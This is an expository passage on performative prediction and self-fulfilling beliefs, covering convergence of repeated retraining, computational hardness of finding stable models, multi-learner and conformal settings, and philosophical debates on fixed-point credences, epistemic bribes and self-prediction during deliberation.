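If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most *εd*, so the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most *βεd*. When the loss has curvature of at least *γ*, a change of that size in the slope moves its lowest point by at most *βεd*/*γ*. Refitting therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *ρ* = *εβ*/*γ*. When *ρ* is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single fixed point, a model that refitting leaves unchanged, and repeated refitting converges to it.

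After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most *ρ*ᵏ times the starting distance. At *ρ* = 0.5, ten rounds reduce this bound by a factor of 1,024. The same reduction takes 66 rounds at *ρ* = 0.9 and 690 at *ρ* = 0.99. A bank that refits its model every quarter would need more than 170 years to complete 690 rounds.

The theorem resembles the 1954 result that a continuous response function has a fixed point, but it requires more and gives a way to find the point. Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is missing. For example, suppose the loss is *yθ*, with *θ* between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* is 0.01 times the current *θ*. Each refit holds *y* fixed, which makes the loss a straight line in *θ*, so the refit always goes to one end of the range. If *θ* starts at 0.5, retraining gives −1, then 1, then −1, and so on, although the model barely affects the data.

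The theorem also assumes that each refit uses unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee convergence only if the number of records per round grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, show how to measure the remaining uncertainty. With *N* records per round and feedback below the threshold, the gap between the fitted parameters and those that unlimited data would give is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The formula for its spread includes errors carried over from earlier rounds. A school could therefore put a confidence interval around its fitted parameters in each round, and narrow it by collecting more records.

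### Past the threshold

When *ρ* is 1 or more, there may be several stable models, or one that retraining never reaches. The curve in the bank run example has three stable models. A newspaper that keeps publishing the probability its last forecast produced is retraining a model with one parameter. Under squared error, *ρ* is then the steepest slope of the curve, which is 1.2. With the weaker reaction that left a single fixed point, *ρ* is 0.9.

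The other kind of failure can occur in the wheat market if farmers react more strongly than before, so that an expected price of *E* leads to a price of 90 − 1.5*E*. The only stable forecast is then 36. A forecaster who starts at 40 and keeps publishing the last price will publish 30, then 45, 22.5 and 56.25, and each miss will be 1.5 times as large as the one before.

In both cases a stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters have a bounded range. If the response has a jump, a stable model may not exist. For example, when the health agency prevents every outbreak it expects, a model retrained on the latest data alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

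### Stable models with high error

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/*γ* of every optimal one, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that *L* is often too large for this bound to limit the distance. They also showed that stability can be a poor substitute for optimality, by constructing a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

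The example is a formula, but it can describe a video service promoting a type of film. The service chooses a promotion level *θ* from 0 to 10, and viewers' taste for the films becomes *z* = 0.8*θ*. The service earns *θz* and pays *θ*²/2 for promotion, so its profit is 0.3*θ*². Profit is highest at *θ* = 10, where it is 30.

Retraining treats the current taste *z* as fixed, and for a fixed taste the best level of promotion is *θ* = *z*. Starting from a promotion level of 10, the service observes a taste of 8 and cuts promotion to 8. Taste then falls to 6.4, and the service cuts promotion again. Its profit drops from 30 to 19.2 and then 12.3, and approaches 0. By the theorem, retraining converges because *ρ* is 0.8, but it converges to zero promotion, the worst available choice.

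In this example, problems start when *ρ* passes 0.5. Miller and colleagues prove that below that value, which is half the threshold for retraining, the performative risk is itself bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so standard methods can search for the optimal model directly. Their proof also assumes that the data produced by an average of two models gives no higher a loss than a blend of the data the two models produce separately.

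They also propose estimating the distribution map first and then calculating the best model from the estimate. This requires records from several different models, so the video service would have to vary its promotion on purpose. The service would also be steering its viewers' tastes, and the calculation includes only the service's own loss.

### Searching for a stable model

When retraining fails past the threshold, another method might still find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete just above the threshold. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

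How close the hard cases come to the threshold depends on the accuracy required. For a tolerance of 0.001, the proof gives hard cases with *ρ* no higher than about 1.07, even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues give a method that is fast in every case when *ρ* is much closer to 1, at a distance proportional to the fourth power of the tolerance.

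PPAD-completeness rules out a fast method only if no fast method exists for the whole PPAD class, as most computer scientists believe. Another result doesn't depend on that assumption. It applies to searches that can learn about the population only by choosing a model and finding which model best fits the resulting data. Just above the threshold, the number of fits such a search may need grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the number doubled with each parameter, a model with 50 parameters could need more than 10¹⁵ fits.

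Both results describe the worst case. The authors prove them by constructing populations whose reactions to a model encode known hard problems, and real populations may react in simpler ways. If the model has a single parameter and the population's reaction has no jumps, a forecaster can find a stable model by repeatedly halving an interval, as in the error-correcting method described earlier. The authors suspect, but do not know, that the problem may also be easier when the data shift only because people change their features to get a better classification, as when loan applicants open or close accounts.

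Adding a penalty for large parameters makes the loss more sharply curved, which can bring *ρ* below 1. But it also changes the problem, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can remove the stable models worth finding.

### Keeping the old models

The hardness results apply to finding a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid them by having an organisation draw at random from its past models, as Perdomo's calibrated forecaster does. Such a mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the whole mixture produces.

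The organisation has to update its models with a low-regret method. Regret is the total loss over *T* rounds minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen afterwards, would have had on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of the *T* models is stable to within Regret(*T*)/*T*, on average over the random samples. Regret grows more slowly than *T* for many standard methods, including forms of gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss.

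The proof works because these methods keep regret low even when an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model. A population that reacts to the model can't make the data any harder to predict than such an opponent could, so the result holds however strongly or abruptly people react. Abrupt reactions matter in practice because decisions often depend on cutoffs. Wisconsin's public schools flag students for help when their forecast falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at that point.

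Refitting to all past data, instead of only the latest, is also a low-regret method for squared error. Against the health agency it forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and later forecasts approach 1/2. For forecasts between 0 and 1, the mixture is at most (1 + ln *T*)/*T* from stable after *T* deployments, which is 0.056 after 100 deployments and 0.008 after 1,000. Here the mixture also approaches the lowest possible performative risk, 0.25, but Farina and Perdomo stress that a stable mixture is not always optimal.

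The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that the updating method is deterministic. Its guarantee is also an average, so any one model in the mixture may be far from stable, and two identical students might receive different forecasts. Nor does it solve the selection problem. On the bank-run curve, it is stable to always publish 0.146, to always publish 0.854, or to toss a coin between the two.

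### Several learners at once

When several banks refit their models at the same time, each one changes the applicants that the others see. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, describe these effects with a "reflexivity matrix". The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the most that learner *i*'s best-fitting parameters can move when learner *j* changes its own by one unit. Retraining converges to a single equilibrium when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest long-run factor per step by which repeatedly multiplying by the matrix can stretch a vector, is below 1.

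Suppose bank A's best fit moves by 2 for each unit that bank B's model moves, B's moves by 0.4 for each unit of A's, and neither bank affects its own data. The matrix is

| | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| On A | 0 | 2 |
| On B | 0.4 | 0 |

Its spectral radius is √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.89. If both banks start 1 unit from equilibrium, their distances are at most 2 and 0.4 after one round, and at most 0.8 each after two. Bank A can move further away at first, but a disturbance has to pass through both banks to return to where it started, so every two rounds multiply each bank's distance by at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

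An earlier condition required the square root of the sum of the squared effects to be below 1. Here it is 2.04, so that condition cannot guarantee convergence. The new condition does, but a small change can remove the guarantee. If each bank also affects its own best fit by 0.2, the radius rises to 1.09 and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems with a radius above 1 in which any learner that sees only its own local information builds up losses in proportion to time. No general guarantee can therefore extend past a radius of 1, though some systems above it may not fail. Their result covers only on the order of 1/(radius − 1) rounds, so a system with a radius of 1.01 has a proven loss over about 100 rounds. The convergence result assumes, among other things, that objectives are strongly convex and that all banks retrain together. Farina and Perdomo's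 guarantee for mixtures needs neither a limit on the cross-effects nor a convex loss, provided every bank uses a low-regret method. But the mixture is over the banks' joint history, with each bank's model paired with those the others were using at the time.

### Prediction sets at a stable model

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, such as "will repay" or "will repay or default". It chooses the sets so that they contain the true answer with a chosen probability, say 90%, if new cases come from the same source as the data used for calibration. Deploying a model can break that condition. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) asked when such sets can be valid for the data that a stable model produces.

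They measure sensitivity differently from Perdomo and colleagues. Their *L* is the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model, so *L* = 1 need not be the same threshold as *ρ* = 1. In their lending example, the bank approves applicants whose scores exceed a cutoff, and *L* is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment times the greatest density of applicants' scores. If a loan changes that chance by 0.3 and the density is at most 2, *L* is 0.6.

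They prove that when *L* is 1 or more, no procedure with a fixed number of records can guarantee both valid and informative sets in every possible environment. The proof uses two environments that are almost identical. In one, the chance of the outcome is 0.001 above the forecast, up to a maximum of 0.999. In the other, it is 0.001 below the forecast, down to a minimum of 0.001. At a forecast of 0.5, the chances are 0.501 and 0.499, which are too close to distinguish with a modest sample. Yet the only stable forecast is 0.999 in the first environment and 0.001 in the second. A set that must be right in both environments has to include both outcomes, which makes it uninformative.

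More records would distinguish these two environments, but any fixed number of records is too few to detect some smaller gap. The result therefore doesn't rule out informative sets in a particular environment with *L* above 1. When *L* is below 1, sets can be both valid and informative, but the data needed grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so *L* = 0.5 takes about 4 times as much data as *L* = 0, and *L* = 0.9 takes about 100 times as much.

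The impossibility also depends on requiring validity at the exact stable point. In either environment, refitting after a forecast of 0.5 changes the forecast by no more than 0.001, so a forecaster could reasonably stop there. Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof for *L* below 1 starts from the fact that sets calibrated on fresh data from the current model are valid for that model, which is true at any *L*. A bank can therefore get valid sets by freezing its model and then calibrating on new applicants, as long as publishing the sets does not change what applicants do.

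## Credences that confirm or undermine themselves

A forecaster can avoid influencing an event by telling nobody what she expects, unless the event depends on the belief itself. Some patients feel better after taking a pill only because they believe it will work, and a speaker may stumble because she expects to.

In the simplest case of this feedback, Reaber's mind reader sets the chance of a claim *A* to *f* of your credence in *A* at a time *t*. Reaber offers a proof that, if you are rational, this credence is a fixed point of *f*.

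### Why a rational credence must be a fixed point

Reaber's proof assumes that you know at *t* that it is *t*, that you know exactly what your credences are (philosophers call this perfect introspection), and that you follow the Principal Principle, which David Lewis formulated in 1980. Roughly, the principle is that if you know the chance of an event is 0.7, your credence in it should be 0.7, whatever else you know about the past.

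Write *P* for your credences at *t*, and let *c* be your credence in *A*.

1. You are certain that your credence is *c*, so conditioning on that fact changes nothing: *P*(*A*) = *P*(*A* | your credence is *c*).
2. You are certain that a credence of *c* makes the chance *f*(*c*), so you can add that too: *P*(*A*) = *P*(*A* | your credence is *c* and the chance is *f*(*c*)).
3. By the Principal Principle, the right-hand side equals *f*(*c*).

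So *c* = *f*(*c*). The proof applies only to the moment of measurement. An hour earlier, you may not know what your credence will be at *t*, and a rational credence in *A* can reflect that uncertainty.

### Why averaging and updating do not settle the choice

Suppose the mind reader uses the bank-run curve, whose fixed points are about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Reaber's proof implies that your credence at *t* should be one of these, but it doesn't determine which.

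One idea is to average over the fixed points, as the outsider did for the twenty-first town. If you think you are three times as likely to end up at 0.146 as at 0.854, the average is 0.323, which is a reasonable credence an hour before the measurement. But you know that if you still hold it at *t*, the mind reader will set the chance at 0.297.

Weighting the two outer fixed points equally gives 0.5, which is also a fixed point, but only because this curve is symmetric. The newspaper's curve has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Weighting all three equally gives 0.533, which is not a fixed point, because holding that credence makes the chance 0.517.

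The usual Bayesian answer is to conditionalise. When you learn some evidence *E*, your new credence in *A* should be your old credence in *A* given *E*. Suppose *E* is the news that the mind reader uses the bank-run curve. Your old credence in *A* given *E* had to include a guess about where you would settle after receiving this news. Conditionalising takes you to the value you guessed, whether 0.146 or 0.854. Two people can therefore learn the same thing and end up far apart because they guessed differently, and the rule doesn't specify which guess to make.

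Reaber thinks the rule can also be wrong. Suppose you are 99% sure that learning the mind reader is using the curve 0.9 − 0.6*p* would make you panic, drop your credence to 0 and keep it there, which would make the chance 0.9. Your old credence in *A* given this news should then be about 0.9. But when the news arrives, you stay calm. Conditionalising would give you a credence of 0.9, which would make the chance 0.36. The only rational credence is the fixed point, 0.5625. A Bayesian could reply that your evidence should include how you react to the news. Reaber answers that you would then need to know your new credence before you could use the rule to work out what it should be.

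Another option is to choose the fixed point with the best expected accuracy. With squared error, the expected loss at a fixed point *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at the middle point of the bank-run curve (0.5) and 0.125 at each outer one. This rules out the middle point but leaves the outer points tied. Always taking the lower point would break the tie, but the choice would then depend on whether the question was framed in terms of *A* or not-*A*. Reaber also finds it implausible that a rational person must pick an extreme fixed point.

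### Is any fixed point permitted?

Reaber leans towards thinking that you may rationally hold any fixed point, and that your credence may move to one at *t* without new evidence. He reasons that if you reach *t* with a credence that is not a fixed point, you can become rational only by moving to one, so it would be odd if the move were irrational. He also finds it hard to see what a ban would achieve, since all the fixed points match the chances equally well.

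Some philosophers think evidence should determine which credence to adopt. In the case of all-or-nothing beliefs, David Velleman argued that a belief can be rational without prior evidence if holding it would make it true. His critics insist that a rational belief must be a response to evidence. Velleman replied that they were generalising from ordinary cases, where a belief has no effect on its own truth.

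Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, argues that the permissive view conflicts with the connection between what it is rational to believe and what it is rational to do. One of Reaber's examples illustrates the difficulty. Laila will agree to a date with you if and only if you believe that she will, and at present you don't believe it. If it is nevertheless rational for you to believe it, because the belief would be true if you had it, then it seems rational to book a table for two, even though she will say no as things stand. The view also has an odd consequence for weaker claims. If you may believe that Laila will say yes, you should also be allowed to believe that either she will say yes or it will snow in July. But if you believed only the weaker claim, she would say no, and you would probably be wrong.

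These objections are weaker against the version with credences. On that version, someone with a credence of 0.146 or 0.854 is rational if she acts on it, so neither has to act on a credence she doesn't have. Judging each person's credences as a whole also prevents the problem with weaker claims, because a coherent person's credence that Laila will say yes or it will snow is never lower than her credence that Laila will say yes.

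The mind reader case also raises the question of whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one attitude. Two people who each face the bank-run curve could hold credences of 0.146 and 0.854, and each would match the chance she faces. Someone who thinks evidence permits only one attitude can reply that each person also knows her own credence, so their evidence differs. Once a person knows that her credence is 0.146, only 0.146 fits. This reply saves the view only by counting a credence as part of the evidence for itself, so it doesn't help someone who has not yet settled on a credence.

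### Choosing a belief for its consequences

Epistemic rationality, the kind concerned with truth and evidence, may give no reason to choose one fixed point over another. Reaber describes a captive whom the king of Mars makes his adviser. Each morning the captive reads a prisoner's file, and the king then has the prisoner executed with a probability equal to the captive's credence that the execution will happen. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point. After many days, the captive might think of himself as deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber compares this to coming to believe that you will be watching channel seven because you pressed a button on the remote control, which nobody considers irrational. He leaves open whether the captive is choosing what to believe.

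If the captive is choosing, it would be strange for him to ignore the prisoners' lives. In a dissertation on self-fulfilling beliefs, Antill (2016) argues that we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. He accepts that this looks like wishful thinking, but argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, reasons to think an outcome good can also be epistemic reasons to believe it will happen.

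Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) turns a similar idea into a formal rule. You find every set of credences that would be accurate if you held it, then adopt the one with the highest expected utility. Under this rule, a patient whose pill works only if she trusts it should trust it. Someone who faces the bank-run curve and wants to avoid a run should hold a credence of 0.146.

She might prefer to have a credence of 0, which would cut the chance of a run to 0.1. FixDT rules this out because she knows the curve. If she tried to hold that credence, she would expect a run with probability 0.1, so her credence would not really be 0.

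People have to learn how their beliefs affect outcomes, and FixDT can prevent them from doing so. Suppose you give equal weight to the true bank-run curve and to a mistaken theory that the chance of a run is always halfway between your credence and 0.854. At a credence of 0.146, the mistaken theory gives a chance of 0.5, so your overall estimate is 0.323, and 0.146 no longer looks like a fixed point. Only 0.854 still does. You adopt it, and the chance really is 0.854, as it would be under both theories. Repeating this will never give you evidence against the mistaken theory. Trying 0.146 once would expose the mistake, but FixDT does not allow you to hold a credence that you expect to be wrong.

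Even without a mistaken theory of this kind, some fixed points are harder to learn than others. A learner who adjusts her beliefs to what happens will tend to reach the fixed points that attract beliefs, even if a repelling one would be better for her.

Choosing credences for their consequences also makes them less useful to other people. A depositor would choose 0.146 and an investor who had bet against the bank would choose 0.854, although both know the same curve, so their credences would partly reflect what each of them wanted. The rule is also risky for someone who overestimates her influence, such as a patient who is right that optimism will ease her pain but wrong that it will shrink a tumour.

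### When every credence is wrong

The mind reader's rule that drops the chance from 0.9 to 0.1 once your credence passes 0.5 has no fixed point. Whatever credence you have, you know it is wrong. Reaber calls this a theoretical dilemma, a case in which there is nothing rational to think.

A sentence can produce the same dilemma without a mind reader. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, studies a sentence π that reads "The probability of π is not greater than 1/2." It is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If the probability is your own credence, π is true when your credence in it is 1/2 or less and false otherwise. The response function is 1 up to 1/2 and 0 above it, so it has no fixed point.

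The sentence π also makes perfect introspection incompatible with the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose your credence in π is 0.3. With perfect introspection, you are certain that it is 0.3, and therefore certain that π is true, so your credence in π should be 1. If your credence is 0.8, you are certain that π is false, so your credence should be 0. The same argument works for any other credence.

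Reaber rejects the suggestion that the best you can do is hold the credence closest to the chance it produces, partly because there may be no closest credence. If *f*(0) is 1/2 and *f*(*p*) is *p*/2 for every other credence, you can make the gap as small as you like by lowering your credence towards 0, but at 0 the gap is 1/2. It's also unclear how to measure closeness, since it might be better to hold a credence of 0.5 when the chance is 0.61 than a credence of 0 when the chance is 0.1. His main objection is that it makes no sense to know the chance and hold a different credence, however small the difference.

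Imperfect introspection could let your credence match the chance you expect. Suppose your credence in *A* is 0.5, but you can't tell whether it is slightly above 0.5 and give each possibility a probability of 1/2. You then expect the chance of *A* to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Reaber doubts that people can rely on being uncertain in just the right way.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and refines them over time. Some of these claims can be about its own probabilities, such as the claim that it will assign a probability below 80% to that very claim. Once the algorithm has learned how such claims work, its probability moves so close to 80% that it is hard to tell which side it will be on. If it were just below 80% in four cases out of five, the claims would be true 80% of the time, and the forecasts would be calibrated.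 The forecaster who alternated between 0.49 and 0.51 against the health agency did something similar. Anyone who could read every decimal place would still know whether each claim was true.

Reaber thinks that strict dilemmas probably arise only for idealised believers with exact credences and perfect introspection, but he finds other cases that could trouble ordinary people. In one, the mind reader has no special powers. Some time after *t*, she asks whether your credence in *A* at *t* was more likely to be above 1/2 or not, and you intend to answer honestly. If you say it was not, she sets the chance of *A* at about 0.9. If you say it was above, or give no straight answer, she sets it at about 0.1.

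If you settle on a low credence, you can foresee that you will report it and make the chance high. If you settle on a high one, you can foresee that you will make the chance low. You could stay near 1/2 until *t*, but once you know your answer, your credence must move to about 0.9 or 0.1. Reaber can't see what would make it move in the right way, and he worries that this may be a dilemma for people like us.

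A continuous response function does not always prevent dilemmas. Suppose the mind reader measures your credence twice and sets the chance at the difference between the two readings. The only credence you can hold both times and be right is 0. But if the first reading is 0, the chance equals the second reading, so a second credence of 0.6 would also be correct. If you expect to move to 0.6, your first credence of 0 is wrong when you hold it. In this example you can avoid the dilemma by staying at 0, but Reaber shows that a continuous function could be built so that every steady credence allows such a move.

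### Accuracy, incoherence and bribes

Many philosophers defend the rules of probability by arguing that they make credences more accurate. They usually assume that the truth doesn't depend on your credences. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that when the truth does depend on them, you should judge a set of credences by how inaccurate it would be if you held it. For the sentence π, this leads to credences that break the rules of probability.

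| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | Truth of π | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | true | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | true | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | false | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 1 | false | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 2 |

A credence of 0.5 in π and 0 in its negation gives the lowest possible error, 0.25. These credences are incoherent because they don't add up to 1. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has twice the error.

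Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can also require a believer to have negative credences, to be wrong about her own credences, or to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, depending on which sentences she considers. What the standard requires also depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Campbell-Moore recommends rejecting it and asking instead how accurate a set of credences is from the perspective of the credences you already have.

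Bets raise a similar problem. If your credence in π is 0.3, then π is true, and someone who buys a bet on it from you at that price will gain 0.7. If your credence is 0.8, then π is false, and someone who sells you the bet at that price will gain 0.8. Since any credence can be exploited like this, Campbell-Moore suggests you should not use your credence in π as a betting price.

Denying the obvious can also make a person's credences more accurate overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves imagined Emily, who is looking at a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each can read her mind. If Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − 0.5*x*.

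Suppose Emily's credences about the ten children match their chances of coming out. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, as she can see, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out, and her total squared error is 1, all of it from her false belief about the child she can see. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, and uses it to argue that a theory based on accuracy gives the wrong advice.

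Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that taking the bribe would be a good act but would leave Emily in a bad epistemic state. An act is good if it brings about what you want, so if Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is her best act. But credences are good if they fit the world, and she shouldn't get credit for changing the world to fit hers. If she took the bribe, she would know that there was a child in front of her, so she would have to regard other credences as more accurate than her own. Konek and Levinstein hold that a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers, or ought to prefer, other credences to the ones she has.

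Like Oesterheld and colleagues' preferred objectives for forecasters, this approach holds the chances fixed while comparing credences. It gives these verdicts on Greaves's cases:

| Case | Chance of the event | Credence with the best expected accuracy if adopted | Credence that Konek and Levinstein permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is about to leap a chasm, and confidence helps | *x*, his credence in success | 0 or 1 | any |
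| Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who doubt themselves | 1 − *x*, where *x* is her credence in promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emily sees a child | 1, for the child she sees | 0 | 1 |

The first two verdicts agree with Reaber's proof, since every credence is a fixed point for Bob and only 0.5 is one for Alice.

Konek and Levinstein accept that their view sometimes requires people to hold credences that they know will be less accurate than others they could have adopted. They compare this to buying a present for your partner. A good present suits what she already wants, so socks don't become a good present because you also give her a pill that makes her want socks. The comparison explains why Emily shouldn't take the bribe, but it may not persuade someone who cares only about accuracy. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes the trade-off. If rational belief aims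 at accuracy in the sense that Caie and Greaves consider, we have to give up rules such as probabilistic coherence, and if we keep the rules, we can no longer say that people should follow them because they lead to the truth.

Suppose Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and otherwise never will. Konek and Levinstein accept that no credence is rational for her. They argue that practical choices can be just as bad. For example, a sensor reads Betsy's preference between two buttons. The button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other pays nothing. Whatever her preferences are, she fails to prefer the button that pays more. Konek and Levinstein blame the situation for this, not the theory of rationality.

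### Imprecise fixed points

Campbell-Moore suggests that imprecise credences could avoid the dilemma. Her reason is that a theory of sentences that refer to their own probability is easier to build if a believer's state can be a set of probability functions. The usual argument for imprecise credences is instead that evidence is sometimes too weak to justify a single number.

This helps with π because a state is now a set of credences, which can stay the same when the response function is applied to each member. A credence of 0 in π makes π true, which calls for a credence of 1, and a credence of 1 makes π false, which calls for a credence of 0. So neither {0} nor {1} is stable, but {0, 1} is, because the response function swaps its members and leaves the set unchanged. No other set is stable, because the response function returns only 0 or 1. When the mind reader sets the chance at 0.9 or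 0.1, the only stable set is {0.1, 0.9}.

Being in the state {0, 1} differs from being 50% confident in π. A credence of exactly 0.5 makes π true, so it undermines itself. For someone in the state {0, 1}, it is unsettled whether their credence in π is above 1/2, so it is also unsettled whether π is true.

This imprecision also does not come from missing evidence, because someone who holds {0, 1} about π already knows the whole response function. If she dropped either member, she would be left with a single credence that undermined itself. By contrast, a depositor with an imprecise credence in a run might narrow it by reading the bank's accounts.

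Reaber raises a serious objection to imprecise credences in the case of the mind reader, who must respond to whatever state she finds you in. Suppose she treats every imprecise state as a low credence and sets the chance at 0.9. If you know this, by the Principal Principle your credence should be exactly 0.9, and your imprecise state is no longer rational. The same happens with any other chance she might assign to imprecise states, as long as you know it. In these cases the response function gives one number for your state as a whole, rather than one for each of its members.

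You might try a weaker standard, which accepts an interval of credences if it contains the chance it produces. The interval from 0 to 1 always passes because it contains every chance, so you could always meet the standard by suspending judgement completely. Reaber replies that this is the wrong attitude when you know the exact chance. Campbell-Moore's proposal therefore suits the sentence π better than it suits Alice and her boss. There need not be a fact about whether an imprecise credence is above 1/2, but Alice either gets the promotion or doesn't.

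Imprecise states also don't help you choose between several fixed points. On the bank-run curve, {0.146}, {0.854} and {0.146, 0.854} are all stable, and so is the interval from 0.146 to 0.854. You could drop either member of {0.146, 0.854} and the remaining credence would be correct once you held it, so knowing the curve gives you no reason to stay imprecise.

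## Beliefs about one's own choices

In the mind reader's cases, someone else sets the chance of a claim and you only form a credence in it. If the claim is about your own choice, you make it true or false yourself. Suppose a diner is deciding between red and white wine. A friend at the table might give a probability of 0.7 to her choosing red, but philosophers disagree about whether the diner can rationally have such a credence while she is still deciding.

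Isaac Levi gave the sceptical view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of it:

- **Weak thesis:** while choosing, a person does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** while choosing, she does not give her options any probabilities at all.

Most defenders apply these only to the choice a person is making now. The diner may give a probability of 0.6 to ordering red next Tuesday.

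### The betting argument

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, the main defenders of the strong thesis, start from the idea that people's credences show in the bets they accept. If you are equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if it rains, your betting rate for rain is 90/200, so your credence is 0.45. Only the ratio of price to prize should matter.

Suppose a friend offers the diner bets on her own order. She prefers white wine to red by an amount worth $4. One bet costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. The $5 profit outweighs her preference, so she buys the bet and orders red. Another costs $4 and pays $6 if she orders red. The profit is only $2, so she refuses the bet and orders white. The ratio of cost to payout is 2/3 both times, but she accepts one bet and refuses the other. Each bet adds a reward for ordering red, which can change the choice it was supposed to measure.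 Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for red, and therefore no credence that she will order it.

Rabinowicz objects that the diner would buy the $10 bet only if she were sure that she would then order red, and being sure would contradict even the weak thesis. He repairs the argument by assuming only that the offer makes red more likely, since a credence cannot be a readiness to accept a bet if the offer of the bet changes the credence. But this version would also rule out credences about what she will order next Tuesday, because a bet made today would give her a reason to order red then. If she forgot the bet as soon as she made it, it would not give her that reason, but a diner who is choosing now has no time to forget.

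Levi's version leads to a different problem. Suppose the diner prefers white, and a friend offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders it. She can order white and collect, so she cannot lose money at any price up to $10, and her betting rate for white is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will order white, and she can no longer regard red as a serious possibility. Levi thinks an option must be a serious possibility, so red is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options left would be those a rational person might take, and the rules of rational choice would never exclude any of them. Levi avoids this result by rejecting credences about one's own choices.

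In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi says he does not think credences about one's own choices are impossible or incoherent. He calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", a by-product that a person should not use to work out what her options are worth. He says his argument relies on equating credences with betting rates and on wanting the rules of choice to exclude some options.

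Critics reject the link between credences and betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would lie awake worrying if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep. Rabinowicz accepts that the diner has no betting rate for red, and concludes that some credences cannot be measured by ordinary bets. In Levi's example, a rate of 1 shows that the diner can make sure of winning the prize, but not how likely she thought white was before the offer.

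Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not influence the diner's choice. She agrees to a price for a bet that pays $10 if she orders red, without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the bet gives her no reason to favour either wine. If her credence in red is 0.6, the bet is worth $6 to her. At a price of $5 she might have to sell it for $1 too little, and at $7 she might have to buy it for $1 too much. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she accepts only a price of $6. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about which side of a bet they will get, so the method would hardly work in practice. It does show that a credence about a present choice could have a meaning in terms of bets.

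### What the credences could be for

Spohn also argues, more simply, that people choose the option they like most, however probable it is, so there is no point in giving them probabilities for their options.

Rabinowicz replies that the diner may have had a well-supported credence in ordering red before she sat down. Starting to deliberate does not weaken her evidence, so she needs a reason to discard the credence. The credence could also help her see which unlikely and unattractive options deserve little thought. Hájek adds that credences are mainly for recording uncertainty, and a person who is deliberating is uncertain. If she is weighing job offers from two universities and one raises its salary offer by $10,000, it is natural for her to become more confident that she will go there, even before she decides.

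Hájek also rejects a step in Levi's argument. The diner may be certain that she will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, and she deliberates to find out.

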